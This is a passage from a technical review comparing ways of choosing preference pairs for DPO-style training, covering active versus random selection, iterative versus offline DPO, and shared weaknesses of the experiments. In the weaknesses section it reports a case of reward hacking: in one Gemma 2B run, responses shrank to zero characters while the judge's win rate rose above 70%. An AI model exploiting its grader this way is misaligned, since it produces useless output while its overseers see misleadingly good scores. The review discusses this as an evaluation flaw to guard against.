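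Active selection was also much slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. When a reward model supplies the labels, that time would be better spent on more random pairs. But when people supply them, even a modest saving in labels could justify three minutes of GPU time.

Oh and colleagues argue that preference training mainly adjusts a modern model's style, so random samples are varied enough. This is plausible for ordinary chat prompts, but less so when the policy almost never produces a good response.

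The active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its responses. Among those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the *largest* implicit gaps, which are the pairs the policy is already most confident about. Yang and colleagues had found that choosing the largest gaps does worse than choosing at random, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Oh and colleagues tested only this one active rule and note that others may behave differently.

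Other active rules look more promising, such as the ensemble method that helped Asghari and colleagues cut the number of labels tenfold. Random selection is a strong baseline that any new rule should have to beat, but these results don't show that it is unbeatable.

Active selection's one advantage was that it sometimes protected the model's general ability. On the harmlessness task, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and the model lost much of that ability. For Gemma 2B with Beaver, a safety-focused reward model, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs and held steady with active selection. On general instructions with the weakest judge, however, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

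### How much of the gain comes from the preference model

Many papers compare their online method with offline DPO and credit the difference to new responses. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that part of the difference comes from the explicit preference model that iterative DPO often uses to label its new pairs. This is a separate reward model trained on the original labels, whereas offline DPO has only the policy's implicit reward.

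One experiment compared offline and iterative DPO using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A reward model based on Mistral 7B served as the true judge and relabelled the data. Both methods started from the same labels, and the explicit preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policies. Iterative DPO did better at both model sizes, although one might expect the methods to do equally well because processing the labels can't create new information about the judge.

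The explicit reward model predicted the judge's win probabilities more closely than the DPO policy did, and it ranked newly generated responses more accurately. This fits Xiong and colleagues' suspicion that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same labels.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai then built an offline method, DP3O, that keeps the original pairs. It trains the policy using both which response won and the explicit model's estimate of how likely that response was to win. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time, without generating new responses. In such settings, much of the gain from iterating may be available without new pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai still think the policy benefits from learning from its own responses. DP3O also trains its preference model from a separate helper model, which may contribute knowledge of its own.

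This is a reason to be cautious about the gap between online and offline DPO in experiments that use a learned judge, such as *RLHF Workflow*. It matters less for comparisons between two online pairing rules, since both use the same judge. It doesn't apply when people label the new pairs, because their labels add information that the original dataset lacks.

### Weaknesses the experiments share

The model that labels the training pairs also grades the result in many of these experiments, including those by Shi, Zhou and Du, those by Oh and colleagues, and those in PILAF. A pairing rule can then look better because the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes faster. In an extreme case from Oh and colleagues, a run with Gemma 2B and Beaver, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while the win rate against the starting model, as judged by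 Beaver, rose above 70%. Yang and colleagues guarded against such failures by adding GPT-4 as a second evaluator. Bai and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, whose judge did not label their training data.

The comparisons also use too few runs to reliably detect the differences between partners, most of which are between 1 and 2 points. If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true difference of 1 point four times out of five takes about 17 runs per rule, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about six. None of these groups reports more than three seeds for its main comparison of pairing rules.

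Methods that use the same number of labels can require very different amounts of computation. A plain pair needs two responses per prompt, while Yang and colleagues sampled eight and Xiao and colleagues sampled up to 400. Comparing methods at equal label counts is right when people provide the labels, but nearly all of these experiments used automated judges, whose labels are easy to get. With such judges, a rule that samples 400 responses per prompt should be compared with a simpler rule that uses the same computing time on more prompts.

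None of these experiments trains an exploring policy like that of Xiong and colleagues, which is updated in each round to be as informative as possible within the KL limit. COPO's bonus counts similar responses but doesn't account for which differences between responses the labels have already settled. The active rule of Oh and colleagues chooses only among the current policy's responses. Jia's PbPO is the closest test, but it has no KL limit. Researchers have probably preferred substitutes because a proper test would require training a second policy in every round and relying on an uncertainty estimate for a neural network.

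The choice of prompts also makes it hard to tell the rules apart. Most of these experiments use ordinary chat prompts, which the starting model can usually answer acceptably, and the theory predicts only small differences between partners on such prompts. A better test would use prompts that the starting model answers well perhaps once in a thousand attempts, because a rule that finds those rare answers could produce a gain much larger than the variation between random seeds.
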